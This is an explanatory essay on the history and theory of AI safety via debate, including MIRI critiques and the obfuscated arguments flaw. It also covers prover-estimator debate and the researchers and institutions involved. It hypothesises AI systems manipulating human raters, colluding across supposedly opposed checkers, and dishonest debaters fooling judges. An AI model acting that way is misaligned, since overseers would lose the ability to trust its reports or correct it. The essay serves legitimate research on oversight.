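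Whether an approach is worth pursuing depends on what success would achieve as well as on how likely it is, and the low likelihood was not what bothered Yudkowsky. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a log of online conversations from November 2021, contains an extreme example about tools for looking inside neural networks. Yudkowsky said he could think of endless ideas for such tools, and that if somebody tested 60 of them and 5% worked, that would make three. He still expected the world to end, because the tools would provide better evidence that a system was planning to kill people but no way to make it stop.

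The charge of misdirected effort is that work on debate and amplification has the same defect. Put together from what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2021 and 2022, it has four parts:

- The work avoids the hardest problem.
- Progress on easier problems does not carry over to the hardest one.
- The same people and money would do more good elsewhere.
- Visible progress reassures the companies that are building the systems.

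Neither of them made the charge against debate in this form. Soares's review does not cover debate or amplification, so applying his argument to them requires some inference.

### The hardest problem

Soares worried about what he called the sharp left turn. He expected that at some point an AI system would quickly become capable in many areas outside its training, and that the good behaviour it had learned would not spread to those areas along with its abilities. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. Then people became far more capable and invented birth control, which let them satisfy some of those desires without having children.

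Debate addresses a different problem, the accuracy of the training signal, and Soares thought a system could go wrong even with a perfect signal. In a conversation he reconstructed, the researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested that developers with an exact measure of what they valued could keep training a system until it was both capable and good. Soares replied that this assumes the system gets all its abilities from training. He expected many to come from elsewhere, as people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. If he is right, debate would not remove the main danger even if its judge never made a mistake.

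The plan in Soares's review that most resembles debate is eliciting latent knowledge, a later project of Christiano's. Developers would train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main system knows, so that they find out as soon as the main system starts to consider deceiving them. Soares predicted that this reporter would fail just when developers needed it. Similarly, scans of animals' brains throughout evolution might make good sense until one species invented a language and began to think about topology. If the reporter did keep up with the main system, developers would have a second very capable system to align.

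Debate partly answers that last objection. The debaters are copies of one model, so neither falls behind the other, and neither needs good intentions to expose the other's mistakes. Amplification looks more vulnerable because its supervisor improves in small steps and would fall behind if the model's ability jumped suddenly.

Yudkowsky did not believe that two opposed AI systems would stay opposed. He wrote in 2022 that schemes of this kind stop working once the systems can reason about each other's code well enough to make deals. A system assigned to check another's designs might approve a harmful one in return for a share of the gains. Shah had himself raised a version of this worry the year before, though he wasn't sure it made sense. He suggested that a smart debater might notice it was playing against itself and refuse to treat the game as zero-sum. Yudkowsky also argued that human checking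 could not be enough, because he thought no AI output was both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to verify before acting on it.

### Shah's proposal and Yudkowsky's answer

Shah raised debate with Yudkowsky on 13 November 2021. He had asked why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic about having a person and an AI system jointly supervise another AI system, which ought to make the supervisor smarter than the system it supervises. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete version, and Shah described training by debate. The debates would begin with easy subjects such as mathematical proofs and move on to questions like whether a minimum wage is a good idea. Eventually they would cover how to carry out a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world.

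Yudkowsky described a hypothetical case at that final stage. The advice is to email a certain DNA sequence to a company and mix the proteins that come back, and each AI system tells its humans that the other's plan is murderous. He asked what the humans should do. Shah replied that if training had generalised perfectly, there would be a large tree of arguments for the right plan, in terms people could understand. Yudkowsky answered, "I flatly disbelieve that entire development scheme".

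Yudkowsky could have made a good objection here from obfuscated arguments, since a false conclusion can also have a tree of arguments behind it. Instead, he thought the scheme would fail sooner, because models trained only on text would not learn serious engineering before some other kind of AI system destroyed the world. He argued that human science grew out of a long history of handling physical objects, from the spatial play of early mammals to flint axes and Lego, and he doubted that a model could recover all that by competing to write text that people like.

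Shah accepted much of this. He had described a deliberately crude version of debate and did not expect it to compete with rival systems. But Yudkowsky's forecast about text now looks wrong, because language models that reason in writing have since become the leading AI systems, and engineers use them every day. Yudkowsky had allowed that a fairly small change in design might produce a different result, though he thought the model would then be dangerous in the same way as its rivals. He also expected amplification to fail at the imitation step even if text models were good enough.

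Shah then asked what would go wrong if the models were capable enough and their training generalised as everyone hoped. He eventually concluded that this question made no sense from Yudkowsky's point of view, because it assumed the whole problem was already solved. "Well YES", Yudkowsky replied. He compared optimists about alignment to alchemists who want a metal as shiny as gold, as hard as steel and able to heal like flesh. The alchemists can keep hoping for such a metal as long as they don't know what produces each property.

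Shah agreed that a very capable system with a bad goal would be deadly, but he still lacked a reason to expect the system to have a bad goal. The arguments he heard often seemed to take that for granted. Yudkowsky later returned to this and gave two main reasons. The first, drawn from evolution, is that training hard on a measure does not produce a system that cares about that measure. The second is that human ratings contain systematic errors. A system that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn those errors too, and would also learn that it can get higher ratings by manipulating the raters.

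Debate can do little about the problem Yudkowsky draws from evolution. But it is meant to reduce errors in human ratings, so by his own account it bears on one of his two main reasons for expecting disaster. He could reply that reducing the errors is not enough, because a capable system needs to exploit only one weakness in the judge, and the flaw found in 2020 is such a weakness. He would then be arguing that debate fails to solve an important problem, which is different from the charge that it avoids one.

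Shah also thought a method could be useful without solving the hardest problem, if it raised the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. His example was a system that proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. To cause a catastrophe, it would need a plan so complicated that the people following it did not realise where it led. Shah saw a reasonable chance that such measures would work for long enough to make the world safe. Yudkowsky thought they would help very little, since a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous whoever carries it out. By the same reasoning, Shah has a reason to pursue debate if it keeps judges reliable for somewhat more capable systems, even if it must eventually fail. For Yudkowsky, it would still fail well before systems were capable enough to matter.

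### What weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky argued that easier work does not carry over because people can't learn from a mistake that kills them. They have to control the first really dangerous system correctly, without having practised on one. Until then, they can train AI systems only on tasks where the systems are too weak to do serious damage and people can still judge the results. Yudkowsky expected the abilities a system learns on such tasks to carry over to dangerous ones, but not its corrigibility, which is its willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

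Shah thought this argument conflated two claims. He agreed that if people build a superintelligence they cannot control and get its alignment wrong, they die. He mostly disagreed that experiments on systems they can control will teach them next to nothing about that situation. He could see why someone might think so: today's systems might lack whatever makes general intelligence work, they might behave well only until they can get away with something worse, or progress might be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe ones. Christiano drew the same distinction in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, accepting that the first critical attempt has to succeed but not that earlier failures are uninformative.

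Yudkowsky replied to Shah with a milder view than Shah had feared. He said that early failures do teach something. In the 1950s a group of scientists met at Dartmouth College, hoping to make major progress on artificial intelligence in one summer. When they failed, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AI the following year.

OpenAI's debates between people fit that description well, since they revealed a serious problem but no solution. Anyone who plans to rely on debate now knows one way it can fail, and nobody had to deploy a dangerous system to find out. This is progress of the kind Yudkowsky allowed for, but his complaint that such lessons do not provide a working method still stands.

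The same episode is relevant to a bet that Shah proposed. Yudkowsky had described a familiar pattern in which young optimists become pessimistic veterans after their ideas fail in practice. With AI, he said, that failure kills everyone, so people should adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realised that Yudkowsky meant failures that nobody survives. But Barnes and Christiano had already become more pessimistic after a smaller failure. This fits Yudkowsky's pattern, except that it happened before any catastrophe.

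MIRI's staff did not think researchers should count on many such warnings. Rob Bensinger, whose comments Soares included in his review, objected to the researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to start by making today's AI systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Bensinger thought that making an image classifier cautious and making a very capable system safe were separate problems, like building a safe bridge and a safe lift. Other people had told Soares that if he was right, language models would prove strangely hard to teach about ethics, and these people could change their minds if that happened. Soares protested that his view did not imply that models would have this difficulty.

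Part of the charge is difficult to test. If Soares and his opponents both expect weak systems to behave well, their good behaviour cannot show who is right. Bad results are more useful, because people have little reason to trust a method with strong debaters if it fails with weak ones.

### Where else the effort could go

Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He thought the hardest problem in alignment was only normally hard but that hardly anyone was working on it, as if everyone in pandemic preparedness were ignoring the worst outbreaks and encouraging people to eat well to strengthen their immune systems. By his rough count, at least nine of the approaches he had looked at either assumed the hard problem away or hoped to avoid it. He included eliciting latent knowledge among these, and would probably have included debate.

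Soares counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that did attack the problem. He said this was no coincidence, because MIRI funded or had offered to fund most of the researchers whose work met his standard. His count therefore depends heavily on MIRI's own idea of what the hard problem is. He also warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and he had written most of the other researchers' lines in his imagined dialogues himself.

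He objected to how the field divided its effort, but he did not ask anyone to stop. He called the people whose plans he criticised commendable, and he was glad that some of them were looking for a way round the problem. His argument is therefore a better reason to send the next new researcher elsewhere than to close down work on debate.

The charge of misdirected effort depends on whether the researchers working on debate and amplification could do more good elsewhere. Soares guessed that at the previous decade's rate of progress, the kind of research MIRI supported would need about a century to provide enough understanding of minds to align them. He hoped that fifty people might do much better than the three to six then trying. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about funding, and wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would produce mostly noise, because neither the field nor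 its funders could recognise real progress. If he was right, funding debate takes little away from the neglected work, since the money would not have bought much of that work anyway. Losing talented people to debate matters more, but only if they could have made progress on the harder problem.

Soares had criticised a proposal for truthful AI, and one of the researchers behind it explained in a comment why they had not tackled the hard part of the problem directly. They could not yet see that part clearly and suspected that a direct attempt would produce work they would later consider irrelevant. They preferred to make progress where they could and return to the hard part from time to time. They also agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. A debate researcher could reasonably give the same answer, but it is less reassuring if nearly everybody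 in the field gives it, which was Soares's complaint.

### False reassurance

Several of these writers worried that safety research would make people complacent, though not in connection with debate. Soares thought that researchers who studied some feature of current AI systems and called it alignment could convince themselves that alignment was easy. Bensinger feared that Armstrong's proposal would give the field a "false sense of progress". Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that almost everyone in AI safety worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper about it.

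Debate could plausibly have this effect. A model that regularly persuaded human judges would look well supervised, and the judges would not know if it had won some of its debates with obfuscated arguments. The developer could then present a good debate record as evidence of safety when it was only evidence of persuasiveness.

The researchers themselves have done little to encourage readers to take comfort from this literature, a good deal of which discusses the method's problems. They published their worries along with the method in 2018 and its main flaw two years later. In 2026 Irving said that there was still no good solution.

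A company can adopt a method and ignore the warnings that came with it. This seems most likely with the 2025 safety case sketch, which a developer in a hurry could use before anyone had shown that debate works well enough to support such a case. But neither Soares nor Yudkowsky named a company that had gone ahead with something dangerous because of research on debate.

Yudkowsky's own disaster scenario, which he described to Shah, does not depend on false reassurance. In it, DeepMind notices that a system in training has begun to manipulate people. The easy fixes would hide this warning sign without removing its cause. Even if the company fully understands this, it has no real fix, and other developers are catching up.

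## The people and institutions that carried the work

The simplest explanation for debate's survival is that a few people kept working on it when they changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate at OpenAI, later brought it to DeepMind, the British government and a new non-profit. If this is the whole explanation, debate's survival is little evidence of its merit.

### Which parts survived

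Debate is the only part of the original programme that researchers still pursue under its own name. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, but by 2026 none of them was leading a research programme on it. Christiano had joined the US government's AI institute. Shlegeris ran Redwood Research, a non-profit best known for work on limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

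Amplification has survived mostly as an ingredient of other methods. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Beth Barnes described one called imitative generalisation. Developers would search for a written guide that lets people label known examples correctly and that they find believable. People who followed a rule that any photograph with snow in it shows a husky might do well on the training pictures, but anyone who knows roughly what a dog is would reject the rule. For a large subject the guide would be too long to read, so people would examine it with the help of amplification or debate. Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

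The AI companies use a looser method related to amplification. In 2026 Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned on some form of scalable oversight, in which models help supervise models so that supervision keeps up as they improve. Christiano hoped amplification would do the same, but scalable oversight doesn't require anyone to split questions into parts.

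Large experiments in which people solve problems in small pieces have hardly continued. Barnes told Filan that debate was easier to study because it needed fewer people. Testing a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, since each must work without seeing the rest of the problem, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. This advantage over HCH is unrelated to which method would work better.

Even research on debates between people lapsed for a while. In a 2019 paper, Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, called for social scientists to study how well people judge such debates. In an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving regretted how little had come of this. He said that Barnes had done a good deal at OpenAI, but that almost nothing happened for several years afterward,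 and that he himself had failed to start human experiments at DeepMind. By 2022 a group at New York University was running new human experiments on debate, and in 2023 it reported a longer study. More recently, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, invited outside researchers to work on problems drawn from Irving and Askell's paper, such as whether to give more weight to judges who are confident.

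### Irving at OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving joined Google Brain in 2015 to work on machine learning for proving theorems, before he moved into AI safety. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew about safety at the time but hadn't seen an approach he thought was good.

When he moved to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes for breaking up problems in language. Irving thought amplification was a great idea but worried that big questions would need very deep trees of subquestions. He developed debate from the thought that much shallower trees might be enough if an opponent helped choose which questions to explore. AlphaGo's success with explicit search also encouraged the group by easing their fear that step-by-step reasoning would be too slow to compete.

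Irving's background helps explain why he stayed with the idea. He said that much of his work since then has applied intuitions from complexity theory about how a weak computer can check a stronger one. In that theory, the defender usually wins if the defender designs the game. He was therefore fairly optimistic that alignment has a solution, but much less sure that anyone would find it in time. That view gives a researcher a reason to redesign a broken protocol rather than abandon it.

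At OpenAI, Irving led a group called the Reflection Team and hired Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. He then led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, which trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, in about 2022, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that experiences like this had made him doubt that good behaviour on familiar tasks will carry over to new ones. This gave him a reason to want a training signal that still works on tasks people cannot judge, however likely he thought debate was to provide one.

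Geoffrey Irving's main contribution to debate in those years was a 2023 theoretical paper on doubly-efficient debate, which he wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras.

### The team in the British government

Irving moved to AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, in April 2024 for reasons other than continuing debate. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few technical people were helping governments coordinate. He had also been uneasy doing safety work at companies when that work might speed up AI as well. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought he should go.

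Most of AISI's technical work at the time was testing models for dangerous abilities and checking how well their safeguards worked. When Irving asked what he would do if others were already doing that, someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. Soon he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

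About a year after he arrived, AISI's Alignment Team published its research agenda and began a series of posts on debate. Hilton (2025) introduced the series in *UK AISI Alignment Team* and described the team's "initial focus" as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. The team acknowledged in the agenda that theory predicted debate would not produce even approximate honesty unless someone solved the obfuscated arguments problem.

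Irving was an author on all six posts in the series, Jacob Pfau on three, and nobody else on more than two. But the team tried to spread the work more widely. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau explained how they would take a safety case built on debate, list everything that would have to be true for it to hold, and turn the gaps into separate problems that many people could work on at once. A mathematician who had never met Irving could then fix one part of debate without taking responsibility for the rest.

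### After the departures of 2026

Irving left AISI in 2026 because moving back to the United States was better for his partner. In June he and several colleagues launched a non-profit called Sequent. They then learned that a friend and former colleague had launched a start-up with the same name about a month earlier, and after two weeks they announced in *We're changing our name* that the non-profit would be called Resolution.

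According to Resolution's founding statement, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came with Irving from AISI's Alignment Team, and more of the team's researchers followed. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks change during training. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to do this research. The founders hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, including research directors who would have considerable freedom but report to Irving.

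Debate has a smaller place at Resolution than it had at AISI. The founders listed five areas of interest, and debate was one method within one of them. They also pointed out that debate is useless if honesty is the best strategy in theory but training never reaches it in practice, which was a reason to combine debate with Timaeus's work on learning. Irving has continued to work on debate, but he no longer expects it to be enough on its own. When 80,000 Hours asked him which approach he would bet on, he named a combination of scalable oversight, learning dynamics and research on the personalities that models develop in training.

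What remains of AISI's debate work is less clear. In August 2026 *The Alignment Project*, the web page for UK AISI's international research fund, still offered grant holders support from the institute's Alignment Team. The fund had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, but it had closed to applications and AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The fund's website still mentions debate, as an example of scalable oversight, among the problems AISI wants researchers to study. But Irving and Pfau, who wrote or co-wrote most of the series, have left, and there is no public sign that anyone has replaced them as leader of debate research at the institute.

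### A second group, in New York and at Anthropic

Sam Bowman, who had a research group at NYU and also worked at Anthropic, built a separate programme. He described it in a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Tamera Lanham at Anthropic helped write up the agenda. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein ran a study with human debaters, and Ansh Radhakrishnan led the first experiments with language models. Irving was not among the collaborators Bowman named.

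Bowman's group used human debaters because language models had only just become good enough for the task. They hired much of NYU's competitive debate team, and the students came in for several hours a week over several months. This was a much more sustained trial of human debate than any Irving managed to arrange at DeepMind.

Bowman also changed the method so that the judge talks freely with both debaters and should become confident only after hearing a fully satisfactory case for one answer. If one debater has argued much better but left some of the judge's questions open, the judge can still report a confidence of 50%. Many debates may then end without an answer, which Bowman accepted so that the answers that do come out could be trusted.

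Bowman's approach gives up the most ambitious part of the 2018 proposal. He said that it fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a human judge. He noted that the original proposal was meant to handle such cases, but that researchers would first have to solve some open theoretical problems. His programme could therefore make progress without repairing the flaw that Barnes and Christiano had found.

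Anthropic had older connections to debate through Amodei and Askell, but that doesn't show that they brought the idea with them out of conviction. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had already disagreed about alignment at OpenAI, and had sketched the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thought that something might change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from above that level. Askell became best known for her work on Claude's character, which has more in common with Amodei's view than with debate.

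DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, also published on debate after Irving left. In July 2024, Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others there, including Brown-Cohen, released a large set of experiments in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. The project had probably begun before Irving left, but the company finished and published it without him.

### The people who moved on

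Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021, four months after she and Christiano published the flaw. She told Filan she was "just doing miscellaneous stuff". She still thought most of the objections people raise when they first hear about debate were fairly easy to fix, though she wasn't confident that it was all fine overall. Her larger doubt was still about knowledge that a model cannot explain step by step. If a debater relied on a rule of thumb because it had worked on all the training data, checking that claim would mean going back through the data.

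At that point she was most enthusiastic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. She then turned to testing models for dangerous abilities, and the magazine Asterisk interviewed her about this work in 2023 in "Crash Testing GPT-4". She also founded METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start what became the Alignment Research Center. Barnes told Filan that it would work on the same kind of problem, how people can find out everything a model knows. Irving described its later work as an attempt to notice when a model is relying on a consideration that nobody anticipated. The timing suggests that obfuscated arguments influenced Christiano's move, but he kept looking for another way to do what debate was supposed to do.

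Ought, the non-profit that had run the experiments on splitting up problems, later built Elicit, an AI research assistant that became a separate company in 2023. Its founders argued that people should supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Elicit kept decomposition as a way of designing software, with language models doing the small tasks that Ought had once given to volunteers.

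### Would it have survived without Irving?

Bowman's experiments probably would have happened even if Irving had left the field after the 2018 paper came out. Bowman had his own students, an employer with powerful models, and a version of debate he could test straight away. He needed the paper, but nothing in his account suggests that he needed Irving to stay.

The attempt to repair the theory may well have depended on Irving. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI developers had done hardly any work on obfuscated arguments, and Bowman had chosen to work on cases where the problem matters less. Brown-Cohen is the person most likely to have carried on without Irving, but he wrote both his 2023 paper and the new protocol in AISI's series with Irving. If Irving had gone back to theorem proving in 2020, people might well have kept citing the blog post about the flaw as a reason for caution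 without trying to fix it.

Irving's persistence was not enough by itself. He led a team at DeepMind but could not get human experiments started there. At AISI he was chief scientist, with unusual freedom to decide what was worth doing, and within about a year a new team had made debate its first subject. Resolution's founders argued that safety researchers in companies struggle to resist urgent work on current models. Irving's experience at DeepMind fits that claim, although the founders had an obvious interest in explaining why they had not joined a company.

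AISI's support is also weaker evidence of debate's merit than an outside endorsement would be. Although the government institute had no history in the field, its chief scientist had co-invented debate, and his colleagues naturally gave weight to his judgement about which research was promising.

### Shared friendships or independent judgement?

Most of the people in this history knew one another. Irving hired Barnes, wrote with Askell, argued with Amodei, and called Christiano his favourite collaborator at OpenAI. Bowman described his agenda as a fork of their ideas. The Australian AI Safety Institute worked on the debate paper of September 2026 and also helps fund AISI's Alignment Project.

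Bowman's work is still the best evidence that debate appealed to people outside Irving's circle for good reasons. Bowman removed debate's most impressive claim, which someone who had taken up the idea out of loyalty would have had little reason to do. His group also compared debate with a simpler setup in which the judge talks to a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. If judges had done just as well with one adviser, the comparison would have shown that the second debater was unnecessary.

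The companies' interest in scalable oversight is weaker evidence of support for debate. Almost any plan for supervising very capable models will use other models to help, so a company can adopt that approach without having any opinion about debate. Irving thinks that some scalable oversight methods will work and others won't, and he worries that the companies will settle on the wrong ones because those do well on today's models. Murfet's decision to join Resolution isn't an endorsement of debate either, since he can continue his own research there.

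### Did the doubters leave?

People sometimes say that a group goes through "evaporative cooling" when its doubters leave and the remaining members are more convinced than the original group was. Irving, one of the doubters who had left AI companies, used the phrase when explaining to 80,000 Hours why people still there are more optimistic than he is that good behaviour will generalise.

Something similar may have happened to debate. The two people who knew the flaw best, Barnes and Christiano, moved to other work within months of publishing it. Yudkowsky and the other critics around MIRI had never belonged to these teams. So by 2025, most of the people deciding whether debate deserved more effort had chosen to work on it.

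Those who stayed sounded less confident as time went on, which suggests that the doubters' departure had not left only believers. The AISI team admitted at the outset that theory was against them. Bowman ended his talk with a list of doubts, including the possibility that human judges have blind spots that training cannot remove. Resolution's founders wrote that they knew of no approach, including debate, that was highly likely to succeed by itself.

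The people who stayed were willing to spend years on a method they thought might well fail. People who considered debate a poor use of time would have left the teams working on it or never joined, so few members had much reason to argue for stopping. Resolution may be a little different, because it also plans to support agent foundations, the kind of mathematical research MIRI long favoured. Irving would then have colleagues from the tradition that produced debate's harshest critics, and their research would compete with debate for the same money.

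Irving also told 80,000 Hours that he had not fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier. That would be around 2024, four years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem and shortly before debate became the first focus of AISI's Alignment Team. Debate's most persistent supporter therefore continued for several years without fully understanding the best argument against it, and he put more people to work on the problem once he did.

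## Turning the flaw into a theory problem

The 2020 finding gave theorists a specific problem to solve. In the original debate game, a dishonest debater could build a false argument with little computation, while the honest debater might need more computation than anyone has to find the flaw. A better game has to be complete, meaning that the honest side can win when it is right, and sound, meaning that a false claim cannot win. Both conditions have to hold when the honest debater has roughly the same computing power as its opponent.

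Cryptographers similarly state what an attacker can compute, then prove that a protocol resists every attacker of that kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, draws this comparison and expresses hope that debate protocols could do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for computer security.

### Writing the whole argument out

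Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it requires little work from both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated an AI system's work as a list of steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Some steps are mechanical, while others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. They modelled human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

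In the simplest version, the debate has three stages:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, predicting what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps is wrong. Bob can find it by checking every step, because he too can predict what a person would say about each one. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge answers at most one question, however long the argument is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind documents like legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions, but where it is too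 expensive to have experts read every line a model writes.

People often disagree, so the main theorem allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to raters and compares their answers with her estimate. The number of ratings needed depends on how far small errors can spread. If shifting every judgement's probability by at most δ shifts the final answer's probability by at most Kδ, the judge needs a number of ratings proportional to K². A small K therefore requires few ratings, but in the worst case K is as large as the number of steps, and the debate saves the judge no work.

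The method's main weakness is that Alice has to write everything out. A trained model may solve a problem in a few steps using patterns it picked up from its training data, while a version of the same reasoning that people could follow might be as long as the training data. If the model takes 1,000 steps and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 more, the full argument has about a million steps.

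If Alice wrote out only her own 1,000 steps and then expanded the one Bob picked into its 1,000 human-sized parts, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. This would bring back the obfuscated argument, because Bob would have to choose among steps that neither debater may be able to check, and Alice could arrange her answers so that exactly one is wrong and nobody knows which. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by giving up recursion, but recursion was the reason for hoping that debate could handle arguments too long to write out.

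*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem she relies on. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. This works only in some cases.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought recursion back by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The game goes like this:

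1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small payment if her answer agrees with his estimate.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how the earlier ones turn out.
4. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the original claim was too high or too low. She gains if his new estimates imply a change in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
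5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the result takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose the question is about a number that is the product of two large primes. Exactly one of those primes is below the number's square root, but Alice claims that neither is. Bob runs a standard test, learns that the number is not prime, and gives her claim a probability of 0%. Alice then splits the range below the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of them does, but nobody knows which.

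Under the old rules, Bob had to guess, with one chance in ten of being right. Now he can give each interval a 90% chance of being empty, while making clear that exactly one is not. That fits his original 0%, so Alice gains nothing. She picks an interval and splits it into ten. Bob gives each new interval a 99% chance of being empty, which fits his earlier 90%. After another split, he says 99.9%. Suppose a person can now check the interval directly. If Alice says Bob's estimate is too low, she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, but she loses 0.999 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She would have done better to admit at the start that there was a factor and collect the small reward.

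### Arguments that hang by a thread

Suppose instead that the number is prime. Alice truthfully says it has no smaller factor and supports this with the same ten intervals. Bob can dishonestly give the same estimates as before. His 0% for the whole claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each interval is wrong by only 10, then by 1 in the next round and by 0.1 in the last. Alice knows he is wrong every time, but the error she can expose becomes tiny.

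Other arguments do not have this weakness. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and all nine do. If Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, his estimates for the studies must imply that at least five don't support it, so those estimates are wrong by at least 56 percentage points on average. Alice picks the study where he is furthest off. If nine pieces of evidence support each study in the same way, and nine more support each of those, his error is still at least 17 points after three rounds.

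Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. A lower ρ means the argument depends less on any one part. ρ is 1.8 for the nine studies and 10 for the ten intervals. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected a mistake in the first preprint's definition of stability.

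### What the theorem needs from a trained model

Suppose a debate has d rounds and Alice's honest arguments are ρ-stable. If she knows the answer to every subclaim and tells the truth, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. If she answers only a fraction p of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that he can shrink with more computation. So if Bob always plays well against her, she gets her highest average payoff by answering nearly every question correctly.

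The proof shows that this Bob exists and is not much larger than Alice, but it gives no practical way to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. It then repeatedly looks for a pattern that Alice could use to tell his estimates from the truth, and corrects his estimates to remove it. Bob needs only a limited number of corrections, but nobody can make them because each one uses the true answers. In practice, training would have to find Bob some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating him several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

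Stability requires a trained model to support its conclusions with enough evidence that no single piece is essential. That is plausible for much of science and for well-tested software, but a mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use debate for everything else.

A model can make a fragile argument stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. Nine studies that all use the same faulty data amount to one piece of evidence, and a dishonest model would have an incentive to present them as independent.

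The argument also needs to have few levels and few subclaims at each level. Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he considers at once, so a model could not give him a hundred together.

The theorem requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims at every level of the argument. This excludes many of the cases that made the 2020 problem worrying. A model may be right about a physics problem because of a pattern it has learned, but be unable to answer the smaller questions that would justify its conclusion. The theorem provides no winning strategy for such a model.

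Finally, Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. This assumption is reasonable if both are copies of one model and Bob can see the material Alice is working from. If Alice is a stronger model, or can keep some of her reasoning to herself, she may know of errors in Bob's estimates that he doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If honest arguments are unstable, Alice's payoff stays below a known threshold, so developers can see that training has failed, and Bob can still defeat false arguments. The method may no longer be safe if developers use majority votes to create stability, because a false claim might then win with evidence that only looks independent.

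### How much did it change?

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter, apparently Beth Barnes, praised the technical work but did not think it should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title somewhat misleading. The title has not changed, although the abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

Someone replied by asking whether she had always thought that obfuscated arguments threatened only completeness, or whether she thought that proving a suitable Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. In the first case, they added, the paper should still be news to most people who knew about the problem. She answered that completeness had been the point from the beginning, since a judge can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples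 in the 2020 post.
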